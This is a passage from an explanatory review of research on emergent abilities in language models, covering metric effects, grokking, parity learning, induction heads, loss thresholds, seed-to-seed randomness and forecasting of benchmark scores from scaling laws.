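*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested partly trained models on MMLU and a similar benchmark, C-Eval. Accuracy, the probability of the right option and the Brier score all began to improve at about the same point, once the loss on the training text had fallen below a certain level. This is good evidence that scoring by accuracy doesn't fully explain the jump. But the paper plots scores against loss, which falls slowly as compute grows. By Kaplan and colleagues' fit, a 5 percent fall in loss takes nearly three times the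 compute, so an improvement that looks sudden when plotted against loss could be more gradual when plotted against scale.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied small Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The Pythia collection includes copies of each model saved every 1,000 steps for most of its 143,000-step training run, so the researchers could test the same model at many stages. The probability of the correct answer stayed very low, then rose abruptly between one saved copy and the next. The answer was a single token and the measure had no pass mark, so neither p^L nor a threshold can explain the rise. However, this jump is over training time, and the larger models acquired the ability earlier on average, so a plot of finished models'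 performance against size could look quite different.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in their seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. On addition problems, the models fell into clusters of better and worse performers, even when the researchers scored each model on a continuous measure, its highest loss on any token in the answer. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports that several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same time, but these include word length and vocabulary, which are weak evidence of whether a model can do a particular task.

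Together, these results show that scoring does not explain every jump. They are weaker evidence of how many of the original jumps were real, because most of the results concern other tasks or changes over training time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the workings of neural networks, also concludes that metrics explain some reported cases but not all.

### When only a complete answer counts

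Wei also argues that exact match is often the right metric. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and any partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo partly agree, saying that the best metric arguably depends on what people want.

Windows on Theory extends this to reasoning, where one wrong step can ruin everything that follows. If a task has 50 independent steps, a model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time finishes it correctly about 0.5 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, that rises to about 61 percent. For a user who needs the finished result, gradual improvement in each step can therefore turn a tool that almost never works into one that works more than half the time.

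This shows that a jump produced by scoring can be important, but not that anything sudden happened in the model. In the hurdle example, the athlete got steadily better at jumping, yet the change in the success rate is still real if all that matters is getting over the hurdle.

### Does a smoother score make jumps predictable?

If a finer metric improves smoothly, a researcher might extend its curve to larger models and use it to calculate their exact-match scores. But finding a smooth metric after a jump is much easier than using one to predict the jump. One commenter in an online discussion of *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* objected that a change of units can make almost any curve look straight or bent, so the shape alone proves little. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the paper doesn't explain how to predict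 which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when.

Wei reports that the loss on several tasks was already improving in models whose accuracy was still near chance, but his team couldn't use it to predict when accuracy would rise. Windows on Theory adds that people often don't know how to divide a complex task into simpler parts until they have solved it, in which case there is no p to measure.

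In a later paper, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tested five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how closely the score on each question tracked training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions when they scored the log-probability of the right answer among all the tokens the model could produce. That share fell to 40 percent when they counted only the probability shared among the listed options. Switching to the Brier score made little or no difference, and switching to accuracy lowered the share further.

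Accuracy and Brier score are hard to predict on multiple-choice questions because a forecaster has to know how the probabilities of the wrong options will change, as well as that of the right one. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.4 on a question with four choices. If the other three get 0.2 each, the model answers correctly and its Brier score is 0.48. If one wrong option gets the remaining 0.6, the model answers incorrectly and its Brier score is 0.72.

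This means a continuous metric alone doesn't make multiple-choice results predictable. The high correlations between log-probability and compute also don't prove that progress was smooth, because a quantity can rise consistently with compute and still jump along the way. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option separately, since the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together. But the probabilities of wrong options could differ by several orders of magnitude among models that gave the right option the same probability.

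## What changes inside a network when an ability appears?

Some of the jumps that still appear under finer scoring, such as the one Baherwani and colleagues found in small Pythia models, happened while a single network was training rather than across model sizes. A single run is easier to study closely because researchers can save copies of the network and compare its parameters before, during and after the jump. In a few cases they have worked out what the network learned and how.

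### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, first reported grokking's delayed rise in accuracy in small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Most of their tasks used modular arithmetic, where counting wraps around as it does on a 12-hour clock, so five hours after 9 is 2. The team used 97 numbers instead of 12 and gave the network each one as an unrelated symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. The network trained on some of the possible equations and had to fill in the answers to the rest.

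In their best-known example, a network was trained on half of the equations in a modular division task. It got nearly all of these right within 1,000 training steps. It got almost none of the other half right until about step 100,000, and it needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right. The chart of this run shows training steps on a logarithmic axis, which makes the late rise look steep. On a linear axis, the rise could take up as much as nine-tenths of the run, so the delay is more striking than the speed of the rise.

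The delay also depends on the amount of training data. On a task about combining rearrangements of five objects, when the network trained on 25 to 30 percent of the equations, cutting the data by 1 percent raised the typical learning time by 40 to 50 percent. With much larger training sets, accuracy on the training examples and on unseen ones rose more or less together.

### How one network learned to add

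In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what a grokking network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible additions on a clock with 113 positions. It soon got these right, but took about 10,000 epochs (full passes through the training data) to start getting the others right.

The finished network added numbers by rotating around a circle:

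1. It placed each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. It represented this position by cos(wa) and sin(wa).
2. It combined the positions of a and b with the school identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching one for sines. This gave the position of a + b, and going past a full turn took care of starting the count again.
3. For each possible answer c, it computed cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

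The network did this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the results, because a single value separates right answers from wrong ones poorly. For 50 + 70, the correct answer is 7. With k = 14 alone, 7 gets 1 and the wrong answer 15 gets 0.998. If all five values count equally, 7 gets 5 in total and 15 gets about 1.4.

To check this account, Nanda and colleagues deleted parts of the calculation. When they deleted the five key frequencies, the network did no better than chance. When they instead deleted the other 95 percent of frequencies, it did slightly better than with nothing deleted.

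They then used the five key frequencies to build two progress measures that change before the test score does. The restricted loss is the network's loss when only the key frequencies contribute to its answers, so it falls as the rotation method develops. The excluded loss is the network's loss on the training examples when the key frequencies are removed, and it stays low as long as the network can rely on memorised answers.

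| Epochs | Phase | Loss on unseen examples | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Memorisation | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Circuit formation | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Cleanup | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

A circuit is a group of parameters that together carry out one calculation. The network built its addition circuit during the 8,000 epochs in which its test results barely changed. Nanda and colleagues think weight decay, a rule that shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, drove the change. The rotation method works with smaller parameters than memorisation does, so weight decay favoured it and eventually removed the memorised answers. The results on unseen examples improved only after that.

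This is strong evidence of gradual change behind a sudden improvement, but the researchers could calculate the restricted loss only because they already knew which five frequencies the finished network used. They also could not predict when the improvement would come.

Weight decay probably isn't the whole explanation for grokking either. The networks in this study never grokked without it or another form of regularisation (a constraint that discourages memorisation). But the network in Power and colleagues' division example grokked with weight decay turned off, perhaps because training on random batches of examples had a similar effect. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different training settings led networks to learn different circuits for the same additions.

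Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on tasks with images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic-like tasks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it even in linear regression, the standard method for fitting a straight line to data. A delayed rise in accuracy therefore does not by itself show that a network has discovered a clever new method.

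### Hidden progress on parities

Memorisation can't explain every long plateau. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) gave networks new examples at every step, so there was nothing to memorise. Their task was a single odd-or-even puzzle, and Michaud and colleagues later combined hundreds of such puzzles. In one version, the answer always depended on the same three of 50 bits (ones or zeros), and the network had to learn which three.

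There are 19,600 ways to choose three bits out of 50, and a network that uses two correct bits and one wrong one is right exactly half the time, the same as guessing. Most types of network showed the same pattern. Neither loss nor accuracy improved for a long time, and then accuracy rose rapidly to 100%.

Barak and colleagues found evidence against the idea that training is a random search that eventually finds the right bits. If it were, some runs should get lucky and finish early, but none did in a million trials. The time a network needed also depended mainly on its random starting parameters, and much less on which examples it saw.

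The largest distance that any one parameter had moved from its starting value did grow during the plateau. From the start, the correct bits affect the training adjustments slightly differently from the other bits, and this difference builds up over many steps.

The team also analysed a simplified network in which the mathematics is easier to follow. The bits, now written as +1 and −1, come in three groups, each with one relevant bit. The network multiplies each bit by a parameter called its weight, adds up each group, and multiplies the three sums together. Training increases the weight on each relevant bit at a rate equal to the product of the other two relevant weights. If every weight starts at 1, all three relevant weights follow the same equation:

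dw/dt = w², which gives w = 1/(1 − t)

Here t is training time, scaled so that the formula reaches infinity at t = 1. The weights on the irrelevant bits don't change. The table applies this to groups of 1,000 bits and treats the sum of the 999 irrelevant bits in each group as normally distributed noise.

| Time | Weight on each relevant bit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50.0% |
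| 0.9 | 10 | 50.8% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 55% |
| 0.98 | 50 | 85% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99.8% |

At t = 0.9, the relevant weights have grown tenfold, but noise from the other bits still masks their signal. Accuracy then rises from near chance to near perfect over the next tenth of the time. The hidden progress is continuous but far from steady, because each weight grows faster as the others get larger.

Finer scoring like that used by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo wouldn't have revealed this progress, because the loss was flat too. Barak and colleagues had to look at the parameters to see it. But two of the network designs they tested had no plateau, and the error fell in roughly a straight line from the beginning.

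### Induction heads

Language models also go through an abrupt change early in training, and researchers have traced it to a specific circuit. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied 34 transformers at Anthropic in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). A transformer contains many attention heads, which pick out earlier tokens in a text and copy information from them. An induction head is an attention head that works with another head in an earlier layer to help the model continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the same text.

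Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", and each word is one token.

1. The earlier head copies information from each token to the one after it. The position of "sat" now also carries the information that the previous word was "cat".
2. At the second "cat", the induction head looks for a position that carries the information "the previous word was cat". It finds "sat".
3. The induction head copies "sat" and makes it more probable as the next word.

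This also works on repeated sequences of random tokens, which the researchers used to identify induction heads. It therefore doesn't depend on what the words mean or on whether the model saw them together in training.

To measure how well a model used context, the team compared its loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. Early in training, the loss on the 500th token was less than 0.15 nats lower. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the difference grew to about 0.4 nats, so the typical probability of the correct token was about 1.5 times as high at the later position. The difference then stayed at about that level for the rest of training. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the average loss briefly fell faster, leaving a bump in the loss curve.

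The changes in individual predictions fit this explanation. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got much better at completing "Dursleys", a name that appears several times. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Olsson and colleagues also changed the models to test whether induction heads cause the improvement in using context or merely appear at the same time. Ordinary one-layer transformers can't form induction heads, because the circuit needs heads in two layers, and such models never got much better at using context. When the team altered the design so that a head could combine information about a token and the one before it, the one-layer model did improve, and deeper models improved earlier than usual. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated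 almost all the benefit of context.

The evidence for large models is weaker. The team didn't remove heads from their largest models, and had only 15 saved copies of each for working out when the changes happened. They acknowledged that something else, such as the layers learning to work together, could have produced both the induction heads and other ways of using context. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later tested somewhat larger models on artificial sequences. Disabling the induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance, while a 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect.

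Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied a simplified transformer mathematically. They found that only three of the directions in which its parameters could change accounted for the new induction head. The time the head took to form grew with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length would make it take about four times as long.

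The gain of 0.4 nats was about the same for models of many sizes with more than one layer, so a chart comparing fully trained models would not show this jump. Brown and colleagues found that larger models benefited more from solved examples. Both findings can be true because the difference in loss between two positions measures only part of what a model can do with its context.

### Grammar in BERT

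Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, found two abrupt changes in BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. First, some attention heads began to focus on grammatically related words, such as an adjective and the noun it describes. Soon afterwards, the model got better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The loss fell steeply across both changes, over about 20,000 to 30,000 training steps, in all three runs. The changes were still abrupt on continuous measures.

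To test whether the grammar scores depended on this attention pattern, the team trained versions of BERT with a penalty or reward for attending to grammatically related words. The table shows the results after 100,000 steps. In the grammar test, the model picks the acceptable sentence from a pair, so guessing would score 0.50.

| Attention to grammatically related words | Loss | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
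| Normal training | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.75 |

The attention pattern does seem to matter for grammar in particular. The rewarded version had an even higher loss than the penalised one but kept its full grammar score, so the penalised model's lower score doesn't seem to come just from being a worse model in general. The penalised model still scored well above chance, so the pattern isn't the only way to learn grammar. A brief penalty at the start of training helped a little, possibly because it gave the model time to learn other useful patterns first, but this advantage faded with longer training.

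A model may therefore need to develop one ability before it can develop another. Chen and colleagues compare this to a chess task in BIG-bench, where only large models could find a checkmate in one move. Smaller models still improved steadily with size at suggesting legal moves, which a model has to do before it can find the winning one.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports an abrupt change in a much smaller model, with 3.6 million parameters, trained to write Shakespeare one character at a time. Around epochs 230 to 250, the average length of its correctly spelled words began to rise from about 1.5 letters to 2.5. For example, the model went from often writing "y" or "yo" to writing "you". The pattern appeared across five seeds, but the study measured only the text the model produced, so it doesn't show what changed inside. The timing is also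 less precise than the paper suggests, since it describes epoch 300 as still approaching the transition, and the number of different correct words grew fastest between epochs 250 and 400.

### How small jumps can add up to a smooth loss

In the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues, a smooth loss curve results from many skills that are each learned separately. The model also applies to a single training run if a skill that comes up half as often takes twice as long to learn.

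Suppose, for example, that the network needs the k-th skill with a frequency proportional to 1/k² and learns it all at once at step 100 × k². Suppose also that each skill lowers the loss by the same amount whenever the network needs it.

| Training step | Skill just learned | Avoidable loss remaining | Cut in the remaining loss from this skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1st | 39% | 61% |
| 10,000 | 10th | 5.8% | 9.5% |
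| 1,000,000 | 100th | 0.6% | 1% |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000th | 0.06% | 0.1% |

The first skill causes an obvious drop in the loss, but by the hundredth the drops are too small to see on most charts. The overall curve is close to a power law, with the loss falling tenfold for every hundredfold increase in training. But on a test of the hundredth skill alone, the model would make no progress for a million training steps and then suddenly succeed. This could also be why induction heads leave a visible bump in the loss while arithmetic doesn't, since repeated text is much more common than sums.

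Michaud and colleagues saw this happen in their small parity networks, where the loss on each version of the puzzle dropped at a different time. If predicting each token depended on a single skill, the losses on individual tokens in the Pythia language models should have clustered around a high value and a low one, but they didn't. The researchers suggest that most tokens depend on several skills, which would make even the loss on a single token fall fairly gradually.

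*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how quickly the loss falls with more training steps. The paper proposes an alternative, the Domino model, in which the time to learn the n-th skill can be proportional to n. In the example above, the network would then learn the tenth skill at step 1,000 instead of step 10,000. Since different assumptions about learning can all produce a smooth curve, the curve alone can't show whether a language model learns in small jumps.

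### From toy tasks to large models

The experiments on addition and parities show that a network can make progress for a long time before its test results improve. A flat score is therefore poor evidence that nothing is changing inside the network. It is much harder to say how often this happens in large language models, because the toy tasks differ from ordinary training in important ways.

The long delay in grokking came from training on a small set of examples thousands of times. Language models usually train on most of their text only once or a few times, so they have less opportunity to memorise it all before generalising. Abrupt learning doesn't require that repetition, though. The parity networks trained on new examples at every step, and when Nanda and colleagues gave their addition network enough data, the delay disappeared but the loss still fell sharply.

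Toy tasks also have one correct method, which a network either has or lacks, whereas a benchmark like MMLU draws on thousands of facts and many kinds of reasoning, which a model can acquire at different times. Nanda and colleagues warned that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their progress measures apply only to small networks on one task. Induction heads are better evidence about language models because they form during ordinary training on text, but they are also unusually simple, and they are useful on almost any text.

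Training a network for longer doesn't have the same effect as making it larger. Barak and colleagues found that wider networks learned parities faster, but that beyond a certain point extra width made little difference. An abrupt change during training can also produce a jump across model sizes, depending on when training stops. Suppose a small network would learn a skill at step 120,000 and a larger one at step 80,000. If both stop at step 100,000, only the larger one has the skill, and a chart of finished models shows a jump. If both train for 150,000 steps, both have the skill and the jump disappears.

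## Does an ability always appear at the same scale?

A small model trained for long enough can sometimes do what a larger one does, so an ability may not require a particular model size. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, proposes that researchers look at loss instead. It argues that a model begins to show certain abilities once its loss on ordinary text falls below a threshold, whatever its size.

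### A threshold in loss instead of size

The researchers trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. The two smaller models trained on 3 trillion tokens and the largest on 2.5 trillion. The researchers saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on 12 tasks. On eight of them, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, the Chinese exam questions in C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. On these, all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then improved gradually.

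The scores of all three models fell on the same curve when the team plotted them against loss, but on most tasks they didn't when plotted against compute. The team also trained 28 smaller runs, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion tokens, and models with equal loss again scored about the same. But these runs stayed near chance on the four hard tasks, so the evidence for a shared curve past the threshold comes from only three training runs.

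A threshold in loss becomes a different threshold in training text for each model size. Suppose that the loss follows a formula like the one Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, with invented numbers:

loss = 1.7 + 300/N^(1/3) + 1000/D^(1/3)

Here N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. If an ability appears at a loss of 2.2, the models need:

| Parameters | Training tokens needed | Training compute (operations) |
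|---|---|---|
| 200 million | Never reaches 2.2 | |
| 300 million | 7.2 trillion | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| 1 billion | 125 billion | 7.5 × 10^20 |
| 8 billion | 23 billion | 1.1 × 10^21 |
| 64 billion | 13 billion | 5.0 × 10^21 |

A developer who trained all five models on 100 billion tokens would conclude that the ability appears between 1 and 8 billion parameters. With 200 billion tokens each, it would seem to appear between 300 million and 1 billion. The compute needed isn't fixed either, since the 300-million-parameter model needs 17 times as much as the 1-billion-parameter model.

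This helps to explain why LLaMA-13B, a later model from Meta, beat GPT-3 on MMLU with less than a tenth of the parameters and less compute. Meta trained it on more text and filtered that text better. The Zhipu team therefore replaced model size with loss in Wei and colleagues' definition of an emergent ability.

It is less clear why four such different tasks share a threshold. Having to learn how to answer multiple-choice questions doesn't seem to explain it, because GSM8K isn't multiple-choice, and RACE, a reading test with prompts much like MMLU's, improved from the start. The team suspects that the four tasks are harder than the rest, which would explain why they start improving late, but not why they all start at the same point.

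There is also evidence that loss alone doesn't determine ability. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) found that larger models did better than smaller ones with the same loss. The gains were 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 percent on three sets of artificially generated text, measured by fitting a simple classifier to the models' learned representations. The Zhipu team replies that the theory behind this result covers only models close to the lowest loss they can reach, while training stops well before that for most large language models.

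### Runs that differ only in their seed

The Zhipu team trained each of its three main models once, so their results can't show whether a second run of the same size would have gone the same way. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, by a group at Harvard, tests this. For its addition task, the group trained small transformers on numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 different seeds at each model size, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into those that had learned to handle longer sums and those that mostly failed.

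An average hides this kind of split. If 20 percent of runs at some size score 90 percent and the rest score 25 percent, the mean is 38 percent, even though no run scores close to that.

Now suppose that the share of successful runs rises to 50 percent at the next size and 80 percent at the one after. The mean climbs steadily from 38 to 57.5 to 77. But developers usually train one model per size, and a chart of three single runs would look quite different:

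| What the chart of three single runs shows | Probability |
|---|---|
| One jump from 25 to 90, between the first two sizes | 32% |
| One jump from 25 to 90, between the last two sizes | 32% |
| No change (all three succeed or all three fail) | 16% |
| A drop from 90 to 25 at some point | 20% |

Nearly two-thirds of such charts show a clean jump, even though the chance of success rises gradually. The jump is equally likely to fall in either gap.

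The Harvard group found much the same in its addition models. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the mean score and the share of runs above 20 percent accuracy mostly rose gradually. The exception was at the smallest sizes, where models with two layers never learned to handle longer sums but some with three layers handled them very well. The group calls this smallest workable size the minimum capacity for the task. It is well below the size at which most runs succeed, so someone who trained only one model per size would probably overestimate it.

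Chance can even make larger models look worse. On a task where models had to count from one number to another, the average score fell and then rose as the networks got wider. The successful runs kept improving, but the share of runs that succeeded fell before it recovered.

To study a real benchmark, the group randomized the parameters in the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5, a family of openly available language models. They then trained the models further on mixtures of news and MMLU questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. This took far less compute than training 80 models from scratch. When MMLU made up 5 percent of the mixture, most runs of the 500-million-parameter model scored near zero. At 10 percent, some stayed near zero and others reached 25 percent or more. Above 20 percent, every run scored around chance or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did so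 consistently at 10 percent.

These models scored zero, which is worse than guessing on a four-option test, because they didn't produce valid answers. The split therefore mostly reflected whether a model had relearned the answer format, not how much it knew. It also appeared in the loss on MMLU answers, so pass-or-fail scoring didn't create it. The runs' training loss, however, formed a single smooth cluster. Models with similar average loss ended up on opposite sides of the split, which is a problem for any strict version of the loss threshold.

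### Random timing in the Pythia models

The Pythia models are closer to ordinary language-model training than partly randomised models and 40-digit sums are. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended the collection to ten runs at each of five sizes. In these runs, the seed determines both the starting parameters and the order and grouping of the training text.

Baherwani and colleagues used all 50 runs to study when particular abilities appear. They counted a run as having an ability if the final model's most probable next token on a test prompt was correct, then searched the run's saved copies for the first one that got it right. On the number-repeating task, every run with 160 or 410 million parameters succeeded, but some of the smaller ones never did. Among the runs that succeeded, the ability appeared at widely different training steps, even when the models were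 the same size.

Three more tasks gave similar results. The model had to complete a broken-up word from earlier in the prompt, continue a numbered list, or end a sentence about John giving something to Mary with "Mary" rather than "John". At around 124 million parameters, the model often still lacked this last ability in most seeds. On all the tasks, larger models tended to succeed more often and earlier.

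The team then tested whether changes in attention were responsible. A head's attention pattern is the set of weights that determines how much it draws on each earlier token. The experiment, known as patching, worked as follows:

1. They took the first saved copy of a model that solved the task and the copy just before it, which didn't.
2. They ran the prompt through the later copy and recorded the attention pattern of every head.
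3. They ran the same prompt through the earlier copy, but forced one head at a time to use its later pattern, and noted how much the probability of the correct answer rose.
4. They picked the 16 heads with the largest effects and replaced their patterns together.

Patching these heads recovered most of the difference between the two copies, but no single head was enough. The number-repeating task, for example, needed two heads that worked together much like an induction head and its partner.

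This is good evidence that the earlier copy already had most of what it needed and mainly lacked the right attention patterns. The evidence is limited, though. The researchers chose the 16 heads because they raised the probability on that same prompt, so some improvement was to be expected. Patching also made the ability appear only slightly earlier, since the saved copies were 1,000 steps apart for most of training.

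Each of these tests also used a single prompt. When Baherwani and colleagues tried several prompts for the same copying task, the ability appeared at different steps depending on the prompt. The most important heads for each prompt still overlapped by 23 percent on average, compared with about 5 percent for randomly chosen heads. So the model seems to use some of the same heads across prompts, but it doesn't master the whole task all at once.

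### Why larger models learn sooner on average

Baherwani and colleagues suggest that attention heads search for useful patterns more or less independently. A larger model usually has more heads, so one of them is likely to find the right pattern sooner. Suppose each head has a 5 percent chance of finding it in any 1,000 steps. With 8 heads, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^8, or 34 percent, and the average wait is about 3,000 steps. With 32 heads, the chance is 81 percent and the wait is about 1,200 steps. Because the search depends on chance, a small model will sometimes learn before a larger one.

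To test the idea, the team trained small transformers on puzzles with a known correct attention pattern. In one, similar to the puzzle Barak and colleagues used, the network saw 16 bits and had to produce 16 more, each showing whether a particular three of the input bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The loss stayed flat for long periods between sharp drops. At one of these drops, two attention heads had just learned which bits mattered for one of the outputs. When the researchers nudged all the heads towards the correct bits from the beginning, the network learned the whole puzzle almost immediately.

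Adding heads lowered the final loss, even when the team kept the network's total width fixed and made each head smaller. A network with 128 heads of the smallest possible size still solved the bit puzzle quickly. On a second puzzle, where the network also had to work out which of several rules applied, heads that small slowed learning. Each head needs some capacity, so adding heads helps only up to a point.

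Adding layers didn't help on the bit puzzle. A one-layer network solved it reliably, while networks with 8 or 12 layers couldn't do so within 10,000 steps. This makes the explanation for the Pythia models tentative, because larger Pythia models differ from smaller ones in more than their number of heads. Baherwani and colleagues also acknowledge that their language tasks were elementary and that none of their models had more than a billion parameters.

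### Can there be both a threshold and an element of chance?

The loss threshold and the random timing come from different kinds of measurement, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. The Zhipu team averaged scores over large benchmarks such as MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. Baherwani and colleagues tracked one prompt at a time, and the Harvard group mostly tested narrow skills.

Chance affects a broad average much less than it affects a single skill. Suppose a benchmark depends equally on 100 skills, and each training run has an independent 50 percent chance of learning each one. Two runs will differ on any given skill half the time. But the number of skills a run learns has a standard deviation of only 5, so most runs learn between 45 and 55.

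Van der Wal and colleagues found that overall accuracy in the Pythia runs was generally consistent across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs were clear outliers, and both had sudden spikes in their loss during training. Yet on two science tests, runs of the same size agreed only moderately on individual answers, roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Some of that disagreement probably came from guessing, since these models are weak, but similar overall scores don't mean that two runs can answer the same questions.

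A lower loss could therefore make an ability more likely without guaranteeing it. This would fit the Harvard group's addition models, which never succeeded below a minimum size and sometimes succeeded above it, more often as they grew. It would also fit the Zhipu team's smooth curves, provided that the benchmarks drew on enough skills for chance differences to average out. If so, two models with the same loss need not have exactly the same abilities.

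No one knows how much chance matters in the largest models. The Harvard group's largest model had only 1.5 billion parameters. The Zhipu team's 32-billion-parameter model took 20 days to train on 2,048 graphics processors, so training it with ten seeds would have taken 200 days on the same machines. In both the Harvard experiments and the Pythia runs, success became more reliable with size. This suggests very large models learn simple skills almost every time, though skills at the edge of their ability may still depend on chance.

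### Data, architecture and prompting

The loss at which an ability appears also depends on the training text. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 6,000 saved copies of models trained in different ways. They plotted each model's loss on general text against its loss on the correct answers to test questions. Changing the training text shifted this relationship substantially, but changing the model's size or replacing a transformer with Mamba, a very different type of network, had little or no effect.

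This supports the Zhipu team's claim that model size adds little once the loss is known, but it also means that a loss of 2.2 is not a universal threshold. A model trained on different text or with a different tokenizer could acquire the same abilities at another loss. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured loss on the answers, so their results also don't show when accuracy would rise above chance. One of their Mamba models never beat chance on ARC Challenge, even though its loss on the correct answers followed the fitted curve.

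Architecture can still change how soon a model learns something. On Baherwani and colleagues' bit puzzle, a network called MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention with a learned but fixed way of combining positions, learned about ten times faster than a transformer. It did worse on their second puzzle, so the advantage depends on the task. Training settings matter too. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that induction heads formed earlier when the network processed more text before each adjustment, although beyond a certain point this raised the final loss.

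The order of training can also matter. Baherwani and colleagues briefly trained 160-million-parameter models on artificial data, such as sequences of matching brackets, before training them on ordinary text. These models learned to repeat earlier material sooner than models trained on ordinary text alone, but they didn't consistently learn to continue numbered lists sooner. The result is preliminary because there were only four seeds and the timing varied so much.

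Finally, the same model can pass or fail depending on how people use it. In a tiny test reported in *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models*, Steele and Katz (2026) asked models to work out a password-like string from facts scattered across several documents. Llama-3, with 8 billion parameters, solved 5 of 15 problems, and the older Llama-2, with 13 billion, solved 1, a gap small enough to be luck. When the researchers split the work among three copies of the same model, without changing its parameters, Llama-3 solved 12 and Llama-2 solved 3. The copies extracted facts, formed hypotheses and made guesses. The system could also revise its hypotheses after wrong guesses, so the gain didn't come from the division of labour alone.

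## Can a jump be predicted before the larger model is trained?

The usual way to forecast a large model's test score before training it has two steps. First, the developer trains a series of smaller models, fits a scaling law to their losses and extends it to the larger model's compute to predict the larger model's loss. The developer then fits a second curve to the smaller models' losses and test scores, and uses it to convert the predicted loss into a predicted score. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) also describes a variant that uses the loss on the task itself instead of the loss on general text.

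Kaplan and colleagues' fit gives a loss of 2.66 nats for one petaflop-day of compute, 2.37 for ten and 2.11 for a hundred. Suppose the two smaller models score 25 percent on a four-option test, the same as guessing. If scores start to rise when the loss falls to 2.2, and gain a point for each further drop of 0.01 nats, the largest model will score 34. If they don't start to rise until the loss falls to 2.0, it will still score 25. The smaller models' results are consistent with both cases.

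### Errors in the predicted loss

Predicting a larger model's loss is the easier part of the forecast, but the error still grows as the prediction extends further beyond the data. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues fitted a scaling law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked it on models with up to 268 million. With thorough tuning, the law held over that range. When they refitted it to several different samples of training runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged at larger scales, mainly because they gave different estimates of the loss that no model can go below.

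Small models' losses are too far above the floor to use for locating it. For example, the curves 1.5 + 1.5C^(−0.08) and 1.9 + 1.1C^(−0.115) have floors of 1.5 and 1.9, but they agree to within 0.01 nats from C = 1 to C = 100. At C = 100,000 they differ by about 0.1 nats, which would change the score in the example above by 10 points.

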